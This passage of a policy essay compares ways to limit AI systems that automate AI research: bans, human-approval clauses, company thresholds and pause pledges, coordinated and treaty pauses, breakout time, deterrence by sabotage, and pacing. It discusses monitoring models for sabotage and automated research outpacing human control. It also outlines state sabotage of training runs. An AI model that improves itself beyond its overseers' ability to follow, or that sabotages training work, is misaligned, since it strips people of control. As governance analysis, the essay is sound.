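The broad wordings forbid much of what developers already do. starship006 predicted in 2024 that the boundary between major and minor contributions would be "far too restrictive to implement or far too weak to be useful" and expected companies to fight any rule that interfered so directly with their research.

The people who wrote the plan answered a similar complaint online by pointing to the definition of found systems, which excludes most ordinary software. A commenter correctly replied that the definition still covers ChatGPT, whose weights come from optimisation. Search programs and spreadsheets are excluded, but the models that developers use for research are not.

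Supporters of the ban can accept all of this, since a law is supposed to change what companies do, and widespread breaches may only show that it is overdue. But the ban has become harder to adopt. In 2024 it would mostly have stopped developers from taking up the practice, whereas now they would have to rewrite their working methods and give up tools that their staff use every day. Inspectors would also have to establish where code and data came from, which is hard when a person has edited a model's output. And the ban would come too late to prevent the loop in the loose sense of the term, because one generation of models already helps to make the next.

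The Beijing clause has the opposite fault. A research director could sign a single instruction allowing agents to improve the company's models for a year. Everything the agents did would have explicit human approval, and the work of the technicians who kept the data centre running could count as assistance. On this reading, even a fully automated laboratory might comply. The clause would still usefully forbid a model to start a training run that nobody had authorised, but it would not stop automated research from outpacing the people in charge of it through ordinary, authorised use.

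### Were humans meant to keep deciding?

A defender of the clause can reply that this reading is too legalistic, because the signatories wanted people to keep making the decisions and a blanket signature hands them over. The text gives this some support, since "assistance" would be a strange word to add if a signature were enough, and the burden of proof on developers would be pointless if any approval would do. *A Narrow Path* has much the same purpose, though its rule is stricter.

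If the rule's purpose decides, the four cases are easier to judge. The coding assistant is acceptable, and so are the training data and the settings search, provided that someone understands what went into them and could reject them. Whether the overnight experiments are acceptable depends on how the researcher reviews them in the morning. A person is still deciding if she reads the results, asks why the agents dropped certain ideas and sometimes sends them back, but not if she only glances at the best score and starts the next batch, even though the paperwork looks the same in both cases.

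In the earlier example of a company that cut its research team while its agents ran more experiments, each person went from checking five experiments a week to 100. In a 40-hour week, that cuts the time for each experiment from eight hours to 24 minutes. Someone might make a real decision in 24 minutes about a small change to a familiar setup, but probably not about a new training method that the agents had devised.

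A workable rule would therefore have to say what the approver must know. A possible starting point is the first safeguard in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, that developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even as those processes become automated. A regulator could check this by inserting flawed changes among the real ones and counting how many the approvers reject. Without such figures, nobody can say whether today's approvals would pass. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that systems capable of recursive self-improvement need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what form it should take.

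So the reply keeps the clause but drops the idea that made this view distinctive. A rule that people must keep making the decisions still lets AI improve AI, but only as fast as people can follow. If real decisions took 10% of the time that the research used to take, and nothing could shorten them, Amdahl's law would cap research at ten times its old speed. A company could raise the cap by having more people decide in parallel, or by having the same people decide faster and understand less. It would have a strong reason to do the second if a rival already had.

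## The view that training should halt at a stated threshold

Threshold proposals set in advance the point at which AI is considered to be improving AI faster than people can follow. Under these proposals, developers may use as much AI in their research as they like until that research reaches a stated level of automation. They must then stop training more capable models, at least until they have met certain conditions.

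Halting at a stated threshold appeals mainly because nobody has to give up useful work early. AI that finds a faulty setting in two hours, or tests ways of supervising stronger models, is valuable and probably not yet dangerous, but a strict ban could stop both uses. Developers would also learn more in the meantime about how automated research goes wrong, so whoever had to decide on a halt would know more than anyone does now.

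A distant threshold is easier to agree on. A company that thinks full automation is decades away loses little by promising to stop there, while one that expects it by 2028 has reason to want its rivals bound by the same promise. Both can sign without settling which of them is right. The promise may then hold them to a course they come to dislike. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that such thresholds are meant to tie a company's hands, so that it must either do what it agreed to, even at great expense, or admit that it didn't.

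Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published thresholds for automated AI research. These are company policies, and each company decides whether it has crossed its own. A company also has more reason to reword its threshold as it gets closer to crossing it.

### Anthropic's changing test

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its safety policy in October 2024 and split it into two levels the following March. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines the lower level, AI R&D-4, as the ability to do everything a newly hired remote researcher at Anthropic could do. The higher level, AI R&D-5, is the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning two years of progress in one.

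The baseline for AI R&D-5 was the average pace of progress from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic measured it in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better methods. It estimated that each year the computing power used in training grew by a factor of 4.2, better algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and improvements after pretraining added a factor of 3, though this last figure was an informal estimate. Together, these factors multiply effective compute by about 35 a year, so two years of progress would be 35², or roughly a thousandfold.

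Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold required enough security to stop thieves without state backing from stealing the model weights, and a written case that the company had dealt with the risks from misaligned models. The AI R&D-5 threshold required at least enough security to stop states from stealing the weights, and probably a similar written case. A developer with those safeguards could continue training.

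On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the lower, entry-level threshold. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that threshold. The new working test was whether a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

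Even that sentence could mean either that AI makes capabilities improve twice as fast or only that it makes researchers twice as productive, which is much easier to reach. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the first.

The wording changed again in July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now includes a company-wide replacement test and a speed test, and meeting either is enough. Anthropic meets the replacement test if its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.

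The speed test requires Anthropic to observe or expect overall AI capabilities improving at least twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined factor of nine. Doubling the rate would fit two normal years of progress into one, for a factor of 81 (9 × 9).

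The July revision also settled how to treat AI that only offsets a slowdown. Suppose the rate of progress would have halved without AI, perhaps because computing power became scarce, but AI kept it steady. AI would have doubled the rate relative to what it would otherwise have been, yet Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. It reasons that the slowdown might go on cancelling out the acceleration, in which case there is no runaway trend. This makes sense if the worry is an intelligence explosion, but less sense if the worry is oversight, because the company might have ten times as many automated experiments to check while its models improved no faster than before.

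Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final judgement about risk. The policy requires outside review if a risk report covers a model past the threshold and the public version omits information readers would need to assess the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, can also require a review, though that review may stay private. The word "expect" in the speed test gives the two officials considerable discretion, and the November 2026 declaration that Zinner reported relied on it.

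### The dropped pledge to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic promised in its policy that if a model needed the stronger security standard, the company would not train models of comparable or greater capability until it had put that standard in place. Anthropic also promised to run exercises to make sure it was ready to pause training.

The promise was spelled out only for the security standard required at AI R&D-4, the entry-level threshold. Anthropic now says its protections meet that standard, so crossing the threshold would probably not have halted training. The higher threshold, AI R&D-5, mattered more because Anthropic had not yet worked out the full safeguards for it and had promised to do so before training any model that reached it. A footnote also allowed the company to lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

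Version 3.0 removed the promise. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It therefore listed what it would do alone separately from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the second list unilaterally.

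The company still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though this promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures, and it will delay until its own are at least as good.

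These promises don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when a pause is most needed and hardest to make alone. Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of one rival with good safeguards and another with poor ones. It might not count two months as a significant lead, and it couldn't say that all its competitors were safe, so it would have no duty to delay.

Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 of its policy as a way to reinforce what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. thezvi thinks it removed the policy's main purpose. He objects that the company will now decide for itself what counts as a strong argument, that it can always find one if it wants to, and that it has dropped the preparations that would keep a pause physically possible. The two promises to delay are commitments, so he goes too far in saying that the new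 policy contains none. But the company can amend those promises, as it had just amended its previous commitments.

Since April, the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause even when it has not promised to, and Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. A company could always pause voluntarily, but the pledge was meant to make it pause even when it did not want to.

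Instead of pausing automatically, Anthropic plans to improve security, test regularly for misalignment, and log all critical development work, using AI to search the logs for signs of sabotage by staff or models. It recommends that the whole industry go further, and that developers past the threshold be able to argue convincingly that even a top-tier state could not steal their models to cause a catastrophe, and that even a company's own chief executive could not misuse them to cause one.

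### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines its "High" level for self-improvement as equivalent to giving each of the company's researchers a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with its researchers in 2024. The framework gives no figure for how much this would speed up research. A good assistant might double one person's output but do little for someone who spends most of the week waiting for experiments to finish.

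OpenAI has promised to halt development at the Critical level, which means fully automated AI research. Either of two indicators can show that a model has reached this level. The leading indicator is an agent that works as a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is a model producing a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is a step like the one from its o1 model to its o3 model, made in four weeks.

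The 2023 draft of the framework expressed a similar idea by treating fully autonomous AI research as one form of Critical autonomy. Its example was a model that could find and confirm a way to halve the computing power needed for a given result. The 2025 test is much harder to meet by luck, because one good discovery isn't enough. OpenAI is currently rewriting the framework and may change or drop the fivefold figure. Under the 2025 version, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence, but OpenAI's leadership makes the decision.

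Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has moved in the opposite direction on speed. Its first edition, in May 2024, gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of significant acceleration. The September 2025 edition includes an acceleration level, which is reached when AI has already helped make progress substantially faster than in 2020–24, for example twice as fast. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because algorithms are only one source of progress.

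The same edition has an automation level for models that can fully replace any team at Google working on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost. At both levels, the company's own governance bodies review a safety case before release or large-scale internal use, and the framework recommends stronger protection for the weights. The framework doesn't require training to halt automatically at either level.

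### The thresholds on one scale

The speed tests become easier to compare if each is converted into years of baseline progress made in one calendar year.

| Threshold | Work that AI must be able to do | Baseline years per calendar year | Baseline | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic AI R&D-4 (2025, dropped) | All the work of an entry-level remote researcher | None stated | None | Security against non-state thieves; case on misalignment; pause while that security is missing |
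| Anthropic AI R&D-5 (2025, replaced) | None stated | 2 | Average pace, 2018–24 | At least security against states; case on misalignment expected |
| Anthropic 3.0 (February 2026, replaced) | None stated | 2 | 2018–24 | Security work, monitoring and reporting; delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026) | All the work of its research scientists and engineers, *or* the speed test | 2 | Expected pace and fastest sustained pace, both without significant AI help | As for 3.0 |
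| OpenAI High (2025) | The work of a strong mid-career engineer assisting each researcher | None stated | OpenAI researchers in 2024 | Security controls |
| OpenAI Critical (2025) | The work of a superhuman research scientist, *or* the speed test | 5, for several months | OpenAI's pace in 2024 | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
| Google DeepMind acceleration (2025) | None stated | About 2 | 2020–24 | Security; safety review before release or large internal use |
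| Google DeepMind automation (2025) | All the work of any Google team improving AI | None stated | None | The same, with stronger security |

Suppose a developer's models now improve 2.5 times as fast as in 2024, mostly because of automation, and the speedup seems likely to grow. If the 2024 pace was typical of the earlier years, the developer has passed every twofold test in the table but is only halfway to OpenAI's fivefold speed test. A new generation that used to take 20 weeks would take eight, while OpenAI's test requires four. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain, so this developer would achieve a 243-fold gain (9^2.5) in a year. The gain would be 81-fold at twice the normal pace and about 59,000-fold at five times.

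The developer would therefore have crossed the threshold set by Anthropic or Google DeepMind but not, on speed alone, the one set by OpenAI. OpenAI's is the only current threshold in the table with an automatic halt. Anthropic and Google DeepMind would cross their thresholds earlier as research accelerates, but they have promised to do less in response.

A change of baseline can also reverse the result. Suppose the developer is moving at 2.5 times its 2018–24 average pace, but had already reached 1.5 times that average before AI contributed much. It passes Anthropic's February test, because 2.5 is more than 2, but fails the July test, because 2.5 divided by 1.5 is only 1.67.

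Real measurements are less clear-cut than this example. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic, reported by The Indian Express, had an interval that extended above and below two. On that evidence alone, it was unclear whether the company had crossed a twofold threshold, but it had clearly not reached a fivefold one.

### Binding several developers

Anthropic's objection to pausing alone would be much weaker if its competitors had to pause too. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in which one developer's test results can lead several developers to pause. When a frontier model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses and the others are told. They then pause work on similar models while the first developer investigates. The developers resume training only after putting adequate precautions in place.

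A pause would also cover models similar to the one that failed. Developers would stop training and releasing them, restrict access to any already in use, and stop publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett are less certain that developers should stop the research itself. This is a minor question for most dangerous capabilities, but it may be the most important one for automated research, since existing agents could keep looking for better methods while no large training run was under way.

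The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor who tests everyone's models, or law. A contract may breach antitrust law, even if the developers have good reasons for it, because competitors would be agreeing to stop making a product. A shared auditor might reduce that risk, because developers would deal with the auditor instead of with one another. A legal duty would bind unwilling developers, though a national law would not bind foreign ones.

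In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. People who agree on this may still disagree about which capabilities are sufficiently dangerous, and the scheme does not specify them. Its threshold would have to be high, because a false alarm would stop several companies at once, but not so high that it missed a dangerous model. The companies could use one of the thresholds in the table, but they would first have to choose between twofold and fivefold.

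An international treaty could also cover developers in different countries. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a two-stage conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Any training run above a stated amount of computing power would face audits of the model, its security and the developer's governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

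Computing power is a convenient first filter because AI chips, as physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, are relatively easy to count. But it is a weak indicator of how much research AI is doing. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed also set the threshold anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 computing operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

Automated research would make any fixed threshold outdated sooner. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year. A model that needs 10^25 operations now would need about 3.3 × 10^24 a year later. If automation doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, it would need only about 1.1 × 10^24, and an unchanged limit would be nine times too loose. One of the reviewed proposals has states meet at least once a year to revise the limit. Another suggestion is to revise it every couple of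 months, which looks more realistic if research has sped up.

The second stage of the treaty depends on evaluations, which provide better evidence of safety than of danger. A model that cannot do a dangerous task under testing is probably safe in that respect, but one that can do the test task isn't necessarily dangerous in practice. An agent might reproduce a published experiment without being able to run a research programme. Some researchers would therefore require developers to show that their models are safe, instead of requiring regulators to show that they are dangerous. That makes it easier to order a halt, but the institutes would still have to decide what evidence of safety was good enough.

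### Setting the line by distance from the danger

All these thresholds are supposed to mark a dangerous capability, or at least the approach to one. A different method, borrowed from nuclear arms control, starts with breakout time, which is how long a cheater would need to get from the permitted level to the dangerous one. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other states could detect a violation and respond.

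For AI, the question would be how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one, such as a system that could improve itself without people. One version of the idea aims for two to three years, so that governments would still have about a year to react if the estimate, which might be badly wrong, turned out to be too long.

Breakout time works differently for AI than for uranium, because a stock of enriched uranium does not help to enrich the next batch. A better permitted model leaves a cheater less distance to cover and also helps to cover it faster. In a simple model,

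breakout time = remaining progress / speed of research,

with remaining progress measured in years at the normal pace. Suppose six years of progress separate an early model from the danger. If states draw the line halfway, three years of progress remain. A permitted model that makes a cheater's research 1.5 times faster leaves a breakout time of two years. If they draw it a year's progress further on, two years remain, and a better model that doubles the speed of research cuts the breakout time to one year. All these numbers are invented, but they show how a slightly higher line can halve the warning.

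States could also lengthen breakout time by limiting how many chips each organisation may hold, since a cheater with fewer chips would work more slowly. They could then permit more capable models if they tightened the chip limits. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, states would have to tighten the limits or lower the threshold, which might mean deleting models that had been legal until then. States cannot recall models that people have already downloaded, so in practice they could not set the threshold below the capability of the best open model.

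If OpenAI meets its March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher, a team with its resources already has a breakout time of less than two years, and a treaty would have to take away models or chips instead of just freezing progress. A team hiding from inspectors would probably have fewer chips than OpenAI, which would slow it down, but nobody knows by how much.

A limit based on breakout time would require a halt while there is still time to enforce one. But both numbers in the formula are guesses, because states would have to estimate the distance to a capability that nobody has built and how quickly a hidden team could get there.

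### Replacement tests and speed tests

Replacement tests and speed tests can give very different results for the same company. Suppose AI does 80% of the research work ten times faster and people do the rest at their old speed. By Amdahl's law, research as a whole goes about 3.6 times faster. If better methods account for half of all progress, as in the earlier invented split, overall progress is about 2.3 times faster. The company passes a twofold speed test while people still do a fifth of the original work, so a halt tied to full replacement would come after much of the acceleration.

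A company could also meet the replacement test without its models improving any faster, if AI could replace all its researchers but it had too few chips to run more experiments. Runaway progress would then be a weaker reason for a halt, though there would still be reason to worry about whether anyone understood the research.

A replacement test gives earlier warning about a particular model. A developer could give a new model a month's worth of real research tasks before using it for the company's own work. An outside auditor could do the same with tasks the developer had never seen. But a job is more than a list of tasks, and deciding whether AI could fully replace a person takes judgement. Anthropic found this hard to decide even about its most junior researchers, whose work ought to be the easiest to describe.

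Speed tests more directly measure the particular danger of automated research, which is progress too fast for people to oversee. They also don't depend on guessing how AI will do the work. But they detect a speedup late. If progress suddenly became five times faster and a developer waited three months to be sure, it would by then have made 15 months of progress at the old pace. Anthropic's wording partly avoids this delay by counting expected progress, but a forecast is easier to dispute than a measurement. An auditor would also need the company's internal scores and training history, and Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment suggest that the public might see little of that evidence.

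A halt designed to protect oversight would therefore work better with both a replacement test and a speed test. Developers could strengthen their checks and prepare to stop when a model met a partial replacement test, such as Anthropic's old entry-level one. A speed-up to about twice the normal pace could then trigger the halt, unless the developer showed that its checks were keeping up. A fivefold speed-up or the replacement of every researcher seems too late for either purpose. No developer has yet adopted this combination, and Anthropic dropped its entry-level test just as it was becoming hard to say that its models had not met it.

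## The view that rival states should enforce the line by threat of sabotage

A developer can reword or drop its own threshold, as Anthropic has done. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on rival states for enforcement instead. They argue that if one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that fear of sabotage could keep every state from trying. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data, when the paper came out.

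### Why automated research could look like a bid for dominance

The proposal's clearest line is "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development. States could keep training better models with AI assisting human researchers, so this line comes later than most of the company thresholds.

*Superintelligence Strategy* gives a hypothetical example of how fast a recursion might go. In it, 10,000 copies of an AI do world-class research at 100 times human speed, which on paper equals the labour of a million researchers. The paper then considers a much smaller overall speed-up, a factor of ten, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year. The factor of ten is an assumption, and a shortage of chips for experiments could make it smaller.

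A speed-up of that size would widen the gap between states, as it would between closed and open models. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China about six months behind the United States. At ten times the pace, six months of progress would equal five years at the old rate. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that the leading state could use its AI scientists to develop weapons faster than anyone could respond, perhaps including some that undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. Rivals would also have reason to fear a recursion that the leading state's own government could not control.

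Wildeford and Delaney doubt that such a gap would open. Progress might stay gradual, China might steal the leader's models, and a state could probably protect its nuclear forces well enough to strike back. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that an attempt to disable a nuclear arsenal could leave dozens of warheads working. These are good reasons to doubt that the first state would dominate, but the threat of sabotage depends more on whether rival governments expect dominance than on whether it would follow.

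### From spying to missile strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and describe a series of increasingly severe attacks. If Chinese intelligence agencies learned that a US company was about to set thousands of AI agents to work on its next model without human researchers, China might start with covert sabotage. An insider could corrupt the training data, or hackers could degrade a training run so that it produces a poor model.

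If the company carried on, China could attack openly, for example by remotely disabling a data centre's cooling system or power supply. The next step would be missile strikes on the data centres, though the authors regard these as a last resort and probably unnecessary. After that, China could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the US a chance to back down before the next.

If the threat works, neither state has to carry it out. The US government concludes that recursive AI self-improvement would probably end in a ruined project or a war, so it keeps its companies from starting it, and China does the same with its own. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a standoff may be the default, and lists precedents, including US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. Neither target could retaliate in the way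 that China and the US could against each other.

Under a treaty to halt training, states would agree on a limit that binds them as well as their rivals, and would accept common inspections. Under MAIM, each state decides for itself what it will tolerate, without any agreement. States could also use force to uphold a treaty. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Unlike a state acting under MAIM, those members would be enforcing a rule they had agreed on.

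Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a way to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can set up an arrangement that is easier to verify. They think wary rivals would not accept a voluntary halt unless someone could detect violations and stop them. MAIM would first provide a way to stop violations, and its threats would give states a reason to negotiate inspections.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

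The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return, but deterrence by sabotage works quite differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | Devastating retaliation | Sabotage, with wider attacks if that fails |
| When it would act | After a nuclear attack begins | Before a project gives its rival a decisive lead |
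| Against what | The attacking country | Models, data centres, and their power and chip supplies |
| How visible the provocation is | A missile launch is hard to miss | Research may look much like ordinary computing |
| Whether the response would work | Almost certainly | Unknown |
| What counts as success | No nuclear war | No destabilising AI project until states can verify limits |

Wildeford and Delaney argue that nuclear deterrence also works because a victim knows who attacked and can still retaliate. They doubt either would hold for AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is preventive, so it doesn't require the victim to identify the attacker or be able to retaliate. A company that expects someone to ruin its training run has reason to hold back even if it would never find out who did it.

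This reply is mostly right. It is in some tension with the op-ed version of the proposal, TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which said that destabilising projects would "provoke retaliation", though this may just be loose wording. The more serious problem is that MAIM may have to rely on punishment if sabotage doesn't work.

### What deterrence would need

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against conditions drawn from research on deterrence. MIRI is a US institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, though the essay speaks for its author and not for the whole institute. It lists seven conditions:

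1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the line.
2. Other states can monitor the line.
3. They can communicate it clearly.
4. They can credibly carry out the threat.
5. They are credibly willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the state would gain by crossing.
7. The state under threat responds to costs and benefits.

The essay finds problems with all seven, but considers the lack of a clear line that others can monitor the main one.

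A state can approach a recursion in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. The word "fully" in the definition makes this easier because much of the acceleration can come before the line is crossed, as with a company's replacement test. If AI did 95% of the research ten times faster, the research as a whole would go about 6.9 times faster, but the few people doing the rest would keep the project on the permitted side of the line.

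Even a clearly defined line would be hard for rival states to monitor. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because better algorithms can matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised US policymakers in January 2025 with a model that cost much less to develop than its American competitors. States might also overestimate a rival's progress. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, for example, the US might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack.

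Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge number of AIs building the next generation without human help is a specific enough line, and that deterrence can work without a precise one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying the threshold, and no rival seems eager to test it. To the objection that a recursion could be over in days or weeks, they reply that most projections allow months or years between its start and superintelligence.

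The point about ambiguity largely answers the third condition, on communication, but helps much less with the second. An ambiguous threat can deter a government that knows what its own companies are doing. But the state making the threat still has to determine whether to carry it out, and the departure of the last few researchers from a project might not change anything visible in satellite images or chip counts.

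Inspections would help, and MAIM's proponents hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. MIRI points out that this is circular if a state needs the inspections to know when its threat applies. Hendrycks and Khoja can reply that spying would be enough to start with, because security at most AI companies is lax. But relying on spying conflicts with Anthropic's recommendation that even a top-tier state should be unable to steal the most advanced models, since that level of security would also hinder spying and sabotage. A government would have to choose between keeping spies out and leaving its projects open enough to reassure its rivals. Delaney accordingly lists stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity among the options for people who favour MAIM.

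MIRI instead proposes drawing the line much earlier, at advanced chip manufacturing or the concentration of computing power that frontier development requires. Rivals could detect either more easily, but stopping there would mean giving up many of the benefits of advanced AI, which MAIM is meant to preserve.

### Delay may not deter

To deter recursive self-improvement, sabotage has to do enough damage to make the attempt not worthwhile. MIRI argues that it would probably only cause delay, because developers save copies of a model during training and can return to an undamaged one. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably damaged only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the strategy games MIRI's author has seen, the US and China often sabotage each other's projects, and both continue more slowly. The sample of games is small, and a game can only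 reflect its designers' assumptions.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the US research organisation RAND, object that even effective sabotage might not deter. A state that gives up its project loses it, and so does a state whose project someone destroys, so it may as well try. A simple model shows how much this matters. Let *V* be the value of a successful recursion, *q* the probability that sabotage stops it, and *C* the extra cost of being sabotaged compared with holding back. Ignoring attitudes to risk, a state would go ahead if

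(1 − *q*)*V* > *qC*.

If *C* is zero, as this objection implies, the threat deters only if sabotage is certain to succeed. If sabotage succeeds 80% of the time, *C* has to be at least a quarter of *V* for the threat to deter.

Going ahead does risk extra losses, because a state that holds back keeps its ordinary AI industry, while an attack could destroy data centres that also serve hospitals and banks. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state determined to go ahead would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. But if the prize is permanent dominance, even a quarter of it is enormous. Sabotage that damages only the AI project may therefore do too little harm to deter a state, which would push its rivals towards threatening targets outside the project.

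A delay could still achieve what the attacker wants. If China is six months behind, setting the US back six months would close the gap, at least until one of them pulled ahead again. Hendrycks and Khoja are therefore right that MAIM could be useful without preventing superintelligence altogether. But it would then only slow AI development, and a state that feared losing control of AI would gain little if both countries reached a recursion together later.

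### Would anyone dare to strike?

A threat of sabotage also invites a counterthreat. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and if the US expects this, their threat of sabotage won't deter it. Arnold describes a worse possibility, in which each side attacks early because it expects the other to. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only missile threats would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

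Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They say frightened governments would consider sabotage anyway, and that agreed steps and regular talks would make them less likely to overreact. They also want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like preparation for a breakout. Whether this answers the objection about escalation depends on what leaders believe. It is persuasive if governments are already close to attacking one another's data centres. Otherwise, a public doctrine of sabotage could make attacks more likely by giving military planners a reason to prepare them.

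Wildeford and Delaney doubt that leaders would believe in the danger strongly enough, or early enough, to risk a war over what most people still consider normal business. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that intelligence agencies already spy on rival AI projects, and that views of what is normal can change. Mutual assured destruction, for example, would have sounded absurd in 1930. Delaney partly agrees, but notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence.

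Some evidence from 2026 suggests that leaders see the prize more clearly than the danger. On September 13, when a reporter asked whether the industry should slow down, President Trump replied, "Whoever wins AI wins." Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, an opinion piece, contrasted that reply with the warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that an open bid for a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke sabotage. It argued from the warning that development should stop immediately, without waiting for a recursion. One offhand remark is weak evidence, but a president who thinks the winner takes everything has a motive both to sabotage a rival and to ignore a rival's threats.

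Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that China would then delay US development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the US would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen. By these estimates, which are one researcher's guesses, sabotage is a serious possibility but can't be relied on to bring about a halt.

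Other specialists are more skeptical. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) treats MAIM as an example of hype about AI's effect on deterrence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published in April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller propose making the systems AI depends on more resilient, partly to avoid disrupting American progress. A state that expects to survive a rival's lead has less reason to attack in a panic. But resilience would also weaken the threat that was supposed to stop a recursion, so the strategy might make war less likely but leave no one to enforce the line.

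## The view that the process should be slowed, not halted

A halt, whether enforced by law or by a rival's threat, needs a defined point at which research stops. Many people inside the AI companies would instead let automated research continue, but no faster than people can understand and check it. Even if human review limits its pace, the research can still produce new medicines, software and safety methods.

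Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, compares slowing the process to "flattening the curve", the pandemic policy of spreading out infections so that hospitals could cope. He thinks a pause might only mean that progress resumes later, from a worse position. With pacing, governments could allow faster progress when security was good and slow it when institutions were falling behind. But he complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice.

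### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The term "pacing" caught on through the July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for it. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the employees wrote that their companies believe they are close to automating AI research, and that capabilities may then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They also argued, as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing the whole frontier don't exist.

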